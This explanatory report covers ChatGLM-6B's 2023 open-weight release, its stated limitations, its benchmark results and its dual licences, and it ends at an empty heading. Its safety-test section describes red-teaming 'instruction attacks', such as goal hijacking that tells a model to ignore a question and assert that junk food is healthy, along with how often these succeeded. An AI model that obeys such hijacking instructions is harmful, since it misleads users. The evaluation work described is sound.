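# The ChatGLM-6B README, Model License and Misuse Disclaimer

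## What was released in March 2023, and the case for releasing it

ChatGLM-6B is a language model that holds conversations in Chinese and English. Its makers are the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), a computer science laboratory at Tsinghua University, and Zhipu AI, a company that started in 2019 and now calls itself Z.ai. On 14 March 2023 they released it online as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), whether or not the training data and code are public. Introductory texts and two licences came with it, and these were almost the only means the developers had of influencing how people used the model once they had downloaded it.

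The model's predecessor, GLM-130B, was much larger, with 130 billion parameters (another word for weights). The same two organisations released it in August 2022. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, describe it as an attempt at an open model at least as good as GPT-3, the 2020 model whose weights OpenAI did not release. They trained it between May and July 2022 on 400 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words, using 96 servers with eight graphics processors each. GLM-130B was a base model, not a chat assistant. The release of ChatGPT that November led the team to work on conversational models.

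Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM*, report that a 130-billion-parameter chat model went live on the team's website on 14 March 2023, and that a smaller, related model, ChatGLM-6B, went up for download the same day and drew far more attention than they had expected. The website was in closed testing at first. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and one of the project's leaders, later listed the large model in his conference slides, *ChatGLM* (Tang, 2023), as not open-sourced and available only through an API, an interface that passes each request to the company's own servers.

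### The model and the memory it needs

ChatGLM-6B has 6.2 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about one trillion tokens of Chinese and English, in sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, and then trained it to answer people. The earliest dated copy of its model card (its description page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models) is THUDM's *ChatGLM-6B* (2023), with file dates of 13 and 14 March 2023. THUDM is the Tsinghua group's publishing name. The card lists the methods used in the second stage as supervised fine-tuning, "feedback bootstrap" and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from example prompts paired with good answers. In RLHF, people's judgements of the model's answers guide further training. The card does not explain "feedback bootstrap".

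In their 2024 account, Zeng and colleagues give RLHF much less prominence than the card did, though they don't deny that it played a part. They write that the developers relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and wrote most of the example answers themselves. The difference matters a little for safety, because they also credit RLHF with reducing unsafe answers and the mixing of languages. The first version of ChatGLM-6B did mix Chinese words into its English answers, until an update in May 2023.

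Zeng and colleagues give two reasons for choosing 6.2 billion parameters: a small model let them try out training methods and data quickly, and it would run on a consumer graphics card. A model has to fit into the card's memory. At the usual 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights alone need 6.2 billion × 2 bytes = 12.4 GB. Quantization stores each parameter less precisely, in one byte (INT8) or half a byte (INT4), which reduces quality somewhat. The stated requirements come from the March model card and the English README, the introductory document in THUDM's GitHub code repository, *ChatGLM-6B* (2023). The README copy used here dates from July 2023 or later.

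| Precision | Weights alone | Model card, March 2023 | English README, July 2023 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (2 bytes) | 12.4 GB | 19 GB | 13 GB |
| INT8 (1 byte) | 6.2 GB | 10 GB | 10 GB |
| INT4 (½ byte) | 3.1 GB | 6 GB | 6 GB |

The 13 GB figure is close to the size of the bare weights, while the March card's 19 GB is well above it. Since the number of parameters stayed the same, the difference presumably lay in working memory or in how the early software loaded the model. At INT4, THUDM put the ordinary memory needed to load the compressed model at 5.2 GB, well above the 3.1 GB for the weights alone. The compression probably covers only part of the network, as it did in GLM-130B, where the team compressed mostly one type of layer. The compressed model still fits on a 6 GB graphics card, but with little to spare, and memory use grows as a conversation continues. An RTX 2080 Ti,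 a gaming card from 2018, has 11 GB.

### Out of the developers' reach

When a model runs as an online service, every prompt passes through the operator's machines. The operator can log or refuse prompts, close accounts, and replace the model or switch it off. The operator can do none of this when the model runs on someone's own computer. The model then works without an internet connection, only the user sees the prompts, and the user can change how it behaves. THUDM's later English README describes a method for adapting ChatGLM-6B that needs only 7 GB of graphics memory, and links to other people's projects that run it on a phone or without a graphics card.

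Recalling the model fails for a similar reason. In May 2023 the developers published version 1.1, which fixed the language mixing, but anyone who had downloaded the March weights could keep using them. Deleting the original page wouldn't achieve much either, because the March 2023 copy of the model card and all eight weight files are on a host other than Hugging Face.

Downloads grew quickly. In *ChatGLM*, slides from a talk in spring 2023, Tang reports that the project gained 10,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) within ten days of release, and later reached 22,000 stars and over a million downloads from Hugging Face. *ChatGLM 系列*, a post on the Chinese technical blog 鹤啸九天 (2023), dates the talk to 29 April, about six weeks after the release. It also reproduces a notice of 14 July in which the developers put the downloads of ChatGLM-6B at over three million.

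Later figures need more care because they appear to be totals for a family of models. In slides from late 2023, *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, Tang (2023) lists over 50,000 stars, over ten million downloads and more than 600 open-source applications under the heading "ChatGLM-6B". But the same slides list 35,471 stars for the group's most popular single repository, and the 2024 paper gives ten million as the year's downloads for all the team's open models together. Downloads also count requests for files, not people, so one busy server can account for many of them. Interest has since fallen. A May 2026 copy of the current model card, THUDM's *ChatGLM-6B*, shows 5,422 downloads in the preceding month. That figure covers only new copies, and there is no count of the old ones still in use.

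### The documents that came with it

Five texts describe or govern the model, and they are easy to confuse.

| Document | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Chinese README (README.md) | The main introduction on GitHub; also the home of the declaration, an appeal to users not to put the model to harmful use |
| English README (README_en.md) | Introduction and instructions for readers of English |
| Model card | A shorter description on Hugging Face, next to the weights |
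| Code licence (LICENSE) | Apache-2.0, a standard open-source licence, for the repository's code |
| Model License (MODEL_LICENSE) | The terms for using the weights |

File dates on the March copy show that both licences were in the first upload, at 00:21 Beijing time on 14 March, about nine minutes before the weights. In March 2023 the model card was in Chinese and covered the model's size, memory needs, installation and citation, with no paragraph on licensing, weaknesses or misuse. A visitor could read the card, copy the sample code and start using the model without seeing any conditions on its use. The current card has a licence paragraph.

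Having separate licences for the code and the weights also makes it easy to assume that the code's licence covers both. Ecosyste.ms' *ChatGLM-6B*, an index entry for someone's copy of the GitHub repository, lists the licence as "apache-2.0". That is correct for the code, but use of the weights falls under the Model License, which has its own restrictions.

### How open it was

The developers called ChatGLM-6B "open-source", a term that doesn't distinguish between the weights, the code, the data, and permission to use them, though a developer can release each separately. They released the weights and the code needed to run and adapt them, but not the trillion tokens of training text or the example answers from the fine-tuning. Permission came with conditions, which changed during 2023.

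Three linguists at Radboud University in the Netherlands surveyed this problem in *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023). They compared 15 chat models promoted as open, as of June 2023, and rated each one open, partial or closed on 13 features. These features covered availability (code, training data, weights, and the data and weights from the human-feedback stage), documentation and access. They found that many projects called themselves open source but used undocumented data, and that few shared the data used to train their models to follow instructions.

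ChatGLM-6B fits that description. The group's later scale covers 14 features and gives one point for each that is open and half a point for each that is partially open. ChatGLM-6B scored 5.5, compared with 12 for BLOOMZ, a model from an international research collaboration, 3 for Meta's Llama 2 Chat and 0.5 for ChatGPT. It got full marks for its base weights and nothing for its fine-tuning data. It also got full marks for its licence, although Liesenfeld and colleagues reserve that mark for systems that a true open-source licence covers in full, and Apache-2.0 covers only ChatGLM-6B's code. Perhaps the scorers checked only one of the two licence files. Under the survey's rule, the licence should have been marked "partial" at best, for a total of 5 or less.

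### The case for release

The team made its fullest argument for openness before ChatGLM-6B, in the ethics statement of the 2022 GLM-130B paper. Zeng and colleagues concede there that people could use such a model for telemarketing fraud, political propaganda and personal harassment, but argue that wide access is the better defence.

The first argument for release is that only governments and large corporations can afford to train models of this size, and nothing guarantees that they will behave well, so keeping models closed does not keep them out of dangerous hands. This is true, but it shows only that restriction is incomplete. Releasing a model does not make a badly behaved government any less capable of misusing it, and it gives everyone else the chance to do so, including small-time fraudsters who could not afford to train one.

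The paper's next argument is about awareness. It argues that without access, individuals cannot even recognise the part a language model plays in a harm. ChatGPT weakened this premise within weeks of the paper's appearance by showing a very large public what machine-written text looks like, even though OpenAI did not release the model's weights.

The third premise is that openness speeds up defensive research, and the paper's example is software that detects machine-written text. But someone misusing the model can start on the day of release, while a detector takes time to build and more time to reach the people who need it. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model until its text no longer resembles what the detector was trained to spot.

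The best premise is that releasing the weights allows inspection. With the weights, researchers can trace what happens inside a model on a given input and look for the sources of bias, falsehood or leaks of private information, which they can't do through an API. This benefit is real and hard to get any other way, but it supports access only for researchers, not for everyone. The team had some experience of this narrower arrangement. By Tang's count, about 1,000 organisations in 70 countries sent requests to use GLM-130B for research between August 2022 and March 2023. A developer who handles requests at least knows who asked. Inspection also works better when researchers have the training data, since many flaws start there, but ChatGLM-6B's data stayed private.

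The recorded reasons for releasing ChatGLM-6B itself are different. They concern usefulness and fair access, and have little to do with harm. In slides from two conferences in late 2023, Tang complains that the techniques behind GPT have become "a secret to all" and presents ChatGLM as a step towards opening them up. The blog that reproduces the July notice lists as one of the model's features that it is small enough for researchers and individual developers to adapt and run themselves. In the English README, THUDM likewise point to developers who want to adapt the model to their own applications.

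Of these, the claim about practical use has held up best, since hundreds of projects built on the family. The claim about secrecy is weaker. People can use and study a model with only its weights, but to make another one they would need the data and the fine-tuning examples. Tang's slides also qualify the ideal by listing the 130-billion-parameter chat model as closed. There may have been good commercial or safety reasons for that, but the slides give none. If secrecy around strong models is the problem, releasing the small model and keeping the large one only partly addresses it.

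The 2022 argument about harm can only partly stand in for the one missing in 2023. A smaller model is easier for a university laboratory to study, which helps the case for inspection. But GLM-130B needed at least four high-end gaming cards, while ChatGLM-6B needs one modest card. The harms named in 2022 require large amounts of cheap, fluent, conversational text, and a chat model on a home computer suits that purpose better than an unwieldy base model.

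All of these arguments also leave out that release is irreversible. A developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one, whatever turns up afterward. So the two choices are not equivalent even where the expected benefits and harms look about equal. The ethics statement weighs openness against restriction as if either could be reversed.

How much this should have counted in March 2023 depends on how much damage the model could do. The team could reasonably have replied that ChatGLM-6B was weak, though they did not make that argument themselves. The scores that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024 put it at 25.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, where guessing earns 25%. It solved 1.5% of a set of primary-school arithmetic problems and none of the programming tasks in a standard test. A model like that can write a plausible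 scam message, but it could not have been much help with anything that takes expertise, so the irreversible decision to release it was a fairly small risk. That argument stops holding as models improve. In June 2024 the same team released the weights of GLM-4-9B, which is only about 50% larger and scored 74.7% on MMLU and 84% on the arithmetic problems.

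## The limitations the developers stated

The developers told readers of the Chinese README that the model was weak. A short limitations section near the end, between the sample conversations and the licence, has four entries.

The README's limitations section is the developers' own account of what their model does badly, and it gives no failure rates or advice. A limitation statement such as "the model may get facts wrong" differs from an evaluation result such as "the model got 95% of these problems wrong", which comes from putting a fixed set of questions to the model and counting the failures. It also differs from a warning, which is advice to users about how to handle a weakness, for example by checking medical answers with a doctor.

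The wording described here comes from a copy from mid-2024 or later. THUDM's Chinese README from mid-2023 has four entries in the same layout, with screenshots in the same places. It is unclear whether the README included this section on release day.

### The four weaknesses

The first limitation the developers list is the model's small size. They write that with only six billion parameters, it has a fairly weak memory and weak command of language, so it may answer factual questions wrongly, and it is not good at logical problems such as mathematics and programming. Two screenshots, which THUDM named "factual_error" and "math_error", accompany this entry, but there is no example of a programming error.

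The next limitation is that the model may produce harmful or biased content. The developers describe it as only preliminarily aligned with human intent, meaning that they had begun training it to behave as people want. They give no example because it might offend.

The third limitation is the model's weaker English. Most of the instructions and answers used in training were in Chinese, with very little English. The developers say that the model therefore answers English prompts much less well than Chinese ones, may contradict its Chinese answers, and mixes the two languages. The contradictions are the most worrying of these problems, because someone who has checked an answer in Chinese can't assume that the English one will match.

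Finally, the developers write that the model is poor at conversation and easily misled, even about itself. They illustrate this with three screenshots, whose file names combine "self-confusion" with Google, OpenAI and Tencent. The screenshots presumably show users leading the model to name each of these companies as its maker. In the README's sample conversation, the model introduces itself correctly as ChatGLM-6B, so it had learned the right answer, but users could still lead it to a wrong one.

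### Facts, mathematics and the question of size

The team published scores for ChatGLM-6B when it released a successor on 25 June 2023. The English README of THUDM's *ChatGLM2-6B* (2023) compares the two models' scores on four standard tests.

| Test | What it contains | ChatGLM-6B | ChatGLM2-6B (chat version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems in words | 4.82% | 28.05% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 tasks, many of them needing several steps of reasoning, on which earlier models did worse than the average person | 18.73% | 30.00% |
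| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions in 52 subjects, four options each | 38.9% | 50.1% |
| MMLU | English exam questions in 57 subjects, four options each | 40.63% | 45.46% |

The model's 4.82% on GSM8K is about 64 correct answers out of 1,319. The testers gave it worked examples and had it write out its reasoning, both of which should have helped. It scored 5.85% on 500 of the problems translated into Chinese, so weak English was not the main problem. The C-Eval results also fit the developers' description. The model scored 48.3% in the social sciences but only 33.3% in science and mathematics, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

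Zeng and colleagues reported lower scores for the same model in 2024, including an MMLU score at about the level of guessing, probably because the test methods differed. The difference hardly matters for arithmetic, but on MMLU it determines whether the model showed any general knowledge.

An outside test from April 2023 shows how much ChatGLM-6B's scores can depend on the test method. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding*, Hui Zeng (2023) tested seven models on 11,845 exam questions. (Hui Zeng worked for a language technology company in Beijing and is not the Zeng of the GLM papers.) The questions came from Chinese medical exams, the national legal qualification, psychology exams and the university entrance exam, and some had more than one correct option. ChatGLM-6B averaged 28.2%, against 41.3% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Its lowest score was 16.9% in law, where no model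 reached 24%. When Zeng gave it five solved examples before each question, its score in the school subject of Chinese rose from 25.6% to 41.1%, but in politics it fell from 32.9% to 22.8%.

These results confirm that the model was weak but cast doubt on the developers' explanation. In Zeng's test, a version of BLOOMZ with three billion parameters, about half the size of ChatGLM-6B, averaged 29.7%, while MOSS, a 16-billion-parameter model from Fudan University, averaged 20.8%. ChatGLM-6B's successor, ChatGLM2-6B, is an even better comparison because it is in the same size class. It came out three months later and solved nearly six times as many arithmetic problems. The team had trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of one trillion and had changed the training method. Small size surely limits what a model can remember, but much of what the developers attributed to size in the README was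 due to training.

A warning would have been most useful for medicine. ChatGLM-6B answered 33.8% of Zeng's medical exam questions correctly. In the sample conversation in both the Chinese and English READMEs, a user who can't sleep asks for advice, and the model gives six tips and suggests seeing a doctor if they don't help. The tips are reasonable, but this is the first answer a new user sees, and it is much better than the exam results would suggest.

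All these scores are now history. The team's own GLM-4-9B did far better a year later.

### Harmful answers and trick questions

The README states only that the model "may" produce harmful output, and gives no measurements. Some measurements existed by April 2023, when *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported tests of 15 models, including the 13 March version of ChatGLM-6B.

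They paid crowd workers to write prompts in Chinese that might provoke an unsafe answer, and paid double for those that succeeded. The prompts fell into 14 categories. Eight covered ordinary subjects, including insults, discrimination, crime, politics and mental health. The other six were "instruction attacks", which use the form of the request to get around a model's training. In one, a user who claims to want to avoid gambling websites asks for a list of them to block. In another, called goal hijacking, the user asks whether junk food is healthy, then orders the model to ignore the question and repeat that junk food is healthy.

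Each model answered each prompt once. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, classified each answer as safe or unsafe, because ChatGPT sometimes refused to do so. A model's score in a category is the percentage of safe answers. The published results come from the public part of the test, about 2,000 prompts.

| Model | Ordinary subjects | Instruction attacks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.58 | 98.09 | 98.37 |
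| ChatGLM, 130 billion parameters | 98.97 | 94.18 | 96.91 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 98.78 | 94.20 | 96.81 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion parameters | 36.24 | 48.88 | 41.65 |

This result is far better than the README's phrase "preliminarily aligned" would suggest. ChatGLM-6B came third of the 15, level with its much larger relative and slightly ahead of ChatGPT on ordinary subjects. BLOOM, a model of similar size that wasn't trained as a chat assistant, gave unsafe answers more than half the time, so the developers' fine-tuning had made a large difference.

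The score has several weaknesses, though. It is an average over 14 equally weighted categories, (8 × 98.78 + 6 × 94.20) ÷ 14 ≈ 96.8, so the eight easier ones outweigh the six attack categories. The attacks succeeded about 5.8% of the time. If each attempt were independent, a persistent user would need about 17 tries on average to get an unsafe answer, and nobody tracks attempts on a home computer. The automatic judge also makes mistakes, and Sun and colleagues list better judging and multi-turn conversations as future work. The test was not fully independent either, because Sun and colleagues were also at Tsinghua, and two of the five, Jiale Cheng and Minlie Huang, co-wrote the 2024 ChatGLM paper.

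The attack results support the developers' remark that the model is easily misled. On goal hijacking, Sun and colleagues report that ChatGPT beat the second-safest model by more than 20 points, which suggests that ChatGLM-6B failed at least a fifth of those prompts. The only evidence that the model gets confused about who made it is the three screenshots, which show that this could happen but not how often.

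### English and version 1.1

THUDM reported solving only one of the listed weaknesses in this model, the mixing of languages. On 15 May 2023 they released version 1.1, after adding English instructions and answers to the training data to balance the Chinese. They write in the English README that this "solves the phenomenon" of Chinese words in English answers.

The developers' evidence is four pairs of answers from before and after the update. Three of the prompts are in English: describe a difficult decision, explain what a computer's motherboard does, and draw up a plan to save electricity at home. The fourth is a request to put a Chinese passage about digital assets into professional English. Four examples that the developers chose can show that the new version sometimes answers correctly, but not how often the old fault recurs or whether the model still contradicted itself between languages,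 which was the more serious complaint.

More than a year later, the limitations section of the Chinese README still listed language mixing as a current fault, although the same document announced the fix further up.

### Who could read the list

The English README has no limitations section. In the copy from 25 July 2023 or later, the licence comes directly after the sample conversations, while the Chinese text puts the four weaknesses and their screenshots between them. The English text does say that compression reduces quality somewhat and that answers get worse once a conversation passes 2,048 tokens. It also mentions the language mixing, but only as a problem already solved. It does not mention false information, harmful content or how easily a user could mislead the model.

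This left out the people who most needed the information, because the developers said the model worked worst in English. They described this weakness and its cause clearly, but in Chinese, which many of the people affected could not read. The English README did link to Hui Zeng's exam results, where a determined reader could have found some evidence of poor performance. In mid-2023, neither README listed the safety test among its outside evaluations, although it would have been better publicity than the exam results.

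The original model card, THUDM's undated early revision of it, and the May 2026 copy of THUDM's current card have no section on weaknesses in either language. An English paragraph in the May 2026 copy describes the model as able to give answers "in line with human preference". The Chinese README makes much the same claim in its introduction, but the qualification appears further down the page.

### What the list leaves out

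The biggest gap is that the developers don't give a rate of harmful or biased answers, or mention whether they tested for them before release. The warning "may generate harmful content" is true of practically every language model. It fits both ChatGLM-6B, which gave about one unsafe answer in 80 on the ordinary subjects of the safety test, and BLOOM, which gave nearly two in three. Someone deciding whether to build a service for schoolchildren on ChatGLM-6B would need to know which of these rates was closer to its own.

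The README doesn't explain where the training text came from or how the team filtered it. Because the data was private, nobody outside the team could check whether it included exam questions.

The developers also give no scores for the compressed model, the version most likely to run on an ordinary graphics card. They write only that compression reduces performance somewhat and that the 4-bit model can still produce natural, fluent text. Fluent text can still be false, so this is poor evidence of the model's accuracy.

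The README of the successor, *ChatGLM2-6B*, does include such a test. Compression to four bits lowers the MMLU score from 45.47% to 43.13% and the C-Eval score, on a smaller set of questions, from 53.57% to 50.30%. With these figures and the benchmark tables, a reader can judge the second model's abilities far better than the first's. The English text, in a copy from mid-2024 or later, also states that the model's answers may be inaccurate and that people can easily mislead it, in a passage refusing responsibility for the consequences. But it has no limitations section, and it contains nothing, in words or figures, like the first README's entry about harmful and biased content.

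## The Model License, clause by clause

ChatGLM-6B has two licences. Apache-2.0 covers the code and lets anyone use, change and sell it. The Model License, which the developers wrote themselves, covers the weights. It bars military use, and the developers can revoke it. They changed the Model License twice in four months but have not changed the Apache-2.0 file in THUDM's Hugging Face repository.

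Some catalogues of AI models list only the code's licence, Apache 2.0. LLM Reference does so in an entry from May 2026, which describes the licence as "OSI-approved" (approved by the Open Source Initiative as meeting its Open Source Definition) and says commercial use is permitted. The entry marks the weights as available and the code as "unknown", so it applies the code's licence to the weights. ApX also lists only Apache 2.0. PromptLayer's *ChatGLM-6B-INT4*, an entry for the compressed version, correctly lists both licences. A defence company that checked only LLM Reference would wrongly conclude that it was free to use the model.

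### Who grants what

*The ChatGLM-6B License*, by the ChatGLM-6B Model Team, has six short clauses, in Chinese and then in English. This section uses the wording of the 8 July 2023 version unless it gives another date.

The definitions clause names the "ChatGLM-6B Model Team" as the licensor, the party giving permission. It defines "Software" as the model's parameters, excluding ChatGLM2-6B and later models. Neither Tsinghua University nor Zhipu AI is named as a party, though the contact address is Zhipu's. A "team" may not be a legal person, which can own rights and sue, so anyone suing over a breach might first have to show that they own the rights. It is also unsettled whether copyright covers parameters, since they are numbers a computer produced through training.

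The grant clause describes the permission in a string of standard terms.

| Term | Meaning here |
|---|---|
| Copyright license | Permission to do things that copyright otherwise reserves for the owner; it does not mention patents |
| Non-exclusive | The team can give the same permission to other people |
| Worldwide | The permission applies in every country |
| Non-transferable | Users cannot hand their permission over to someone else |
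| Non-sublicensable | Users cannot give other people permission of their own |
| Revocable | The team can withdraw the permission |
| Royalty-free | Users pay nothing for it |

The word "revocable" should worry a business most. The licence contains no grounds for revocation, no notice period and no method of notifying users. A court might well require reasonable notice, but a company that has built a product on the weights can't tell from the text how long it would have to replace them.

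The English grant is also narrow. It permits users "to use the Software" but does not mention copying, changing or sharing it, so on a literal reading, fine-tuning the model exceeds the licence. Other clauses make little sense on that reading. Users must include the licence's notices in "all copies or substantial portions" of the software, which implies that they may make copies. They must not copy, modify, distribute or create derivative works of it for military or illegal purposes, a restriction that would be unnecessary if the licence already barred those acts for every purpose. The Chinese grant avoids the problem because it gives "a copyright licence" without naming any acts. The developers also published instructions for fine-tuning the model, so they can hardly have meant to forbid it.

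The muddle probably comes from the MIT licence, a short and very permissive licence from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that grants the rights to use, copy, modify, merge, publish and distribute software, among others. Whoever drafted the Model License seems to have moved most of that list into the prohibitions and left only "use" in the grant. The notice requirement also comes from the MIT licence. It requires users to reproduce "the above copyright notice", but no copyright notice appears above it. The obvious way to comply is to include the whole licence file with every copy.

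### The restrictions, in two languages

Two sentences in the licence restrict use. One bars use for any military or illegal purpose. The other bars acts that may undermine China's national security and national unity, harm the public interest, or infringe people's rights and interests. The licence defines none of these terms. For example, an army hospital that uses the model to write appointment letters is a military user, but it isn't clear that its purpose is military. It also isn't clear which country's law determines whether a purpose is "illegal", although it is probably China's.

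The English and Chinese texts differ slightly. The English says "China's national security", while the Chinese says only "national security" (国家安全). In a Chinese legal text that normally means China's, so a Beijing judge would probably read the two alike, but a reader elsewhere could take the Chinese as protecting any country. The English also covers acts that "may undermine" security, while the Chinese is somewhat narrower, covering acts that endanger it. The English protects "the rights and interests of human beings", while the Chinese term, 人身权益, refers to rights of the person such as life, health and reputation, not property. A scam that only takes money therefore fits the English better, though the ban on illegal purposes covers it in both versions.

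No clause settles which language prevails. The English came first, and the Chinese looks like a translation of it, because the list of forbidden acts uses 复制 twice, once for "copy" and once for "reproduce". That is a reason to treat the English as the better guide to what the drafters meant. However, the governing-law clause applies the law of the People's Republic of China and sends every dispute to the People's Court in Beijing's Haidian District, where Tsinghua is located. The court works in Chinese, so the Chinese text would probably carry more weight there.

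The two remaining clauses, on warranty and liability, concern what the developers refuse to answer for.

### Three versions in four months

THUDM's file history on Hugging Face shows three versions of the Model License. The earliest is dated 13 March because of the time difference with Beijing.

| Date | Languages | Commercial use allowed? | Contact address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2023 | English | No (inferred) | GLM-130B mailing list |
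| 24 May 2023 | Chinese and English | No | GLM-130B mailing list |
| 8 July 2023 | Chinese and English | Yes | Zhipu AI |

The ban on commercial use is clearest in the Chinese text that the ChatGLM-6B Model Team added in May. That text grants rights only for "non-commercial research purposes" and forbids commercial, military and illegal use.

The evidence for the March wording is indirect but strong. The May edit left the English grant and restriction clauses unchanged, and in July the ChatGLM-6B Model Team cut words from those two clauses. *The GLM-130B License*, written by the GLM-130B Model Team for an older model, matches the English text almost word for word. In the two places where words were cut, it has "solely for your non-commercial research purposes" and "commercial, military, or illegal purposes". The March licence almost certainly had the same wording in both places.

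The security clause also came from the older licence. The programmer Simon Willison quoted it from that licence in *6 items tagged "licenses"* on 10 January 2023, two months before ChatGLM-6B was publicly released.

The May edit added the Chinese text and changed the names of the licence, the licensor and the software to ChatGLM-6B's. The old names were presumably GLM-130B's, as the contact address was. If so, for its first ten weeks ChatGLM-6B came with a licence for a different model. The compressed INT4 version was not corrected in May. Its THUDM history has licence files from 19 March and 8 July, but none from May.

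### When commercial use became free

Dates for the removal of the commercial ban range from early July to 14 July 2023 because the team changed the two models' licences on different days. It removed the ban from ChatGLM-6B's licence on 8 July, which fits the "early July" dating, and from *The ChatGLM2-6B License* on 14 July. The public announcement, which covered both models, also came on 14 July, according to LongPort's *Big Model "Android Moment"*, an item on an investment app.

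The conditions are harder to reconcile than the dates. The licence of 8 July does not mention registration. In the next edit to the repository, THUDM added a sentence to the model card allowing free commercial use "after completing the questionnaire", with a link to an online form. According to LongPort's account of the announcement, businesses had to register and also obtain authorisation. That is stricter, because a company can fill in a form by itself but the team could refuse authorisation.

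### A shop bot, an old copy and an arms firm

Suppose a firm fine-tunes ChatGLM-6B on its help-desk records and starts selling a customer-service bot in August 2023 without filling in the questionnaire. On the licence alone, it has a good case. The licence no longer bans commercial use, it permits fine-tuning on any sensible reading, and the model card refers users to it for the terms on the weights. But the card's sentence about the questionnaire is good evidence of what the team meant to permit, and the team could also revoke its permission. The firm would therefore be unwise to rely on the licence alone when it could fill in the questionnaire.

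The firm's obligations also depend on how it delivers the bot. If the model runs on the firm's own servers, its clients never receive the weights. If the firm installs the model on each client's computers, it is distributing copies and must include the notices. Because the firm cannot sublicense, each client must rely on permission directly from the team. A client that uses the bot commercially might then need to register too.

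The March licence was in force in April 2023, so someone who downloaded the weights then and kept them was almost certainly not allowed to use them commercially. If that licence did name GLM-130B, pointing this out would not help the user. Without a licence for ChatGLM-6B there is no permission at all, and a court would more likely treat the name as a mistake. The July version's definition covers ChatGLM-6B's parameters without distinguishing between releases, so the user can probably rely on the newer terms for the old copy from 8 July onwards. That version has no term excusing commercial use before that date.

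The effect of stricter terms is less clear. The licence ends with a note that it is "subject to update to a more comprehensive version", but does not specify whether an update binds people who already have the weights. The developers could argue that because they can revoke the permission, they can also narrow it. A user could reply that nobody told them about the change, and that the only agreement they ever saw was the file that came with their copy.

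A military contractor outside China is the easiest case to judge from the licence's text. If it uses the model to plan supply routes for any army, it breaks the ban on military purposes in every version whose text is known. If the army is a rival of China's, it may also break the national-security clause. In practice, the contractor faces little legal risk. The model runs offline, so the team would have to learn of the use from a leak or a boast. It would then have to sue in Haidian, prove a loss from the use of a model it gives away, and persuade a court in the contractor's own country to enforce the judgment. A large contractor with a compliance department might still avoid the model, because a clear breach of licence is awkward in an audit or a public tender.

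### Whether use restrictions reduce harm

BigScience (2022), the research collaboration that made BLOOM, adapted the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* from BLOOM's licence so that other developers could use it. The licence sets out the general case for use restrictions. People want the model, so the developer can attach conditions to it, which give the developer terms to enforce if misuse comes to light. Anyone who passes on a modified version has to include at least the same restrictions, so the restrictions should survive however often people adapt the model.

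The Model License restricts how ChatGLM-6B may be used but has only a weak way of passing those restrictions on. Its notice must accompany copies of the weights, but people who chat with the model on a website receive no copy and may never see the notice. BigScience's licence counts running a model as an online service as distribution, and requires the operator to bind its users to the restrictions. The Model License places no such duty on a firm that runs ChatGLM-6B as a customer-service bot.

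Vagueness is a serious objection to the Model License in particular. A student who uses the model to draft a debating speech for Taiwanese independence could well be undermining "national unity" as a Beijing court understands it, and almost anything controversial might harm "the public interest". BigScience instead listed 13 restricted uses, including exploiting minors, impersonating people without their consent, spreading machine-written text without disclosing its origin, and taking fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Some entries are also vague, but a user can at least go through the list.

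The two licences also differ in the uses they prohibit. BigScience's licence bars medical advice. ChatGLM-6B's allows it, and its developers' own sample conversation about sleeplessness includes a mild form of it. ChatGLM-6B's licence also bars military use, which is not on BigScience's list.

Another objection is that nobody monitors compliance. Supporters can fairly reply that the same is true of most contracts, and that a rule can influence people who expect no inspection. Companies with lawyers read licences, and investors and customers ask about them. But this works best on the people who were least likely to commit fraud or harassment anyway. Those acts are also already illegal, and a scammer who ignores the criminal law will ignore a licence too. The Model License mainly adds a ban on lawful military use, plus a private claim for the developers that would be slow and expensive to bring.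 This reduces harm, but probably only a little.

Use restrictions also conflict with the Open Source Definition, which does not allow a licence to exclude any field of activity, however objectionable. The reasoning is that software can't stay shared if each author adds a list of disapproved users, and that people who combine many components could not keep track of all the lists. If openness should count for less with language models because they can do more damage than most software, that would justify a well-drafted restriction, but not calling the result open source. AboutCode, which maintains a public database of licences, classifies BigScience's licence as "Proprietary Free" and GLM-130B's as "Non-Commercial".

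### The licences of later GLM models

THUDM licensed its next models in much the same way. Since 14 July 2023 the ChatGLM2-6B licence has had the same restrictions and the same Beijing court for disputes, and in its next edit THUDM added the registration form to the model card under the heading "More Open License". ChatGLM3-6B got its own Model License on 26 October 2023. In its model card, THUDM again opened the weights to academic research and asked other users to register.

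The mismatch over registration disappeared in the 2024 licence for CogVideoX, the group's video-generation model. *The CogVideoX License*, by the CogVideoX Model Team, allows free use for academic research and requires commercial users to register and obtain a "basic commercial license" through an online form. THUDM later pointed ChatGLM-6B's card to the same form but left the registration rule out of ChatGLM-6B's licence. The CogVideoX licence also covers rights in generated content, which the ChatGLM-6B licence does not, and assigns them to the user as far as local law allows. GLM-4's weights had a separate licence too, according to a model card that AlphaNeural reposted.

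The old terms still matter because people still download the old models. In August 2026 the card for *ChatGLM2-6B* showed 429,014 downloads in the preceding month, and still carried a request for commercial users to fill in the form. By then Z.ai had moved on to GLM-5.2, which the Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) ranks among the world's top "open-source" models. It is still worth reading the licence for each GLM release before using it, because the developers also called ChatGLM-6B open-source while barring businesses from using it.

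## The appeal against harmful use and the refusal of responsibility

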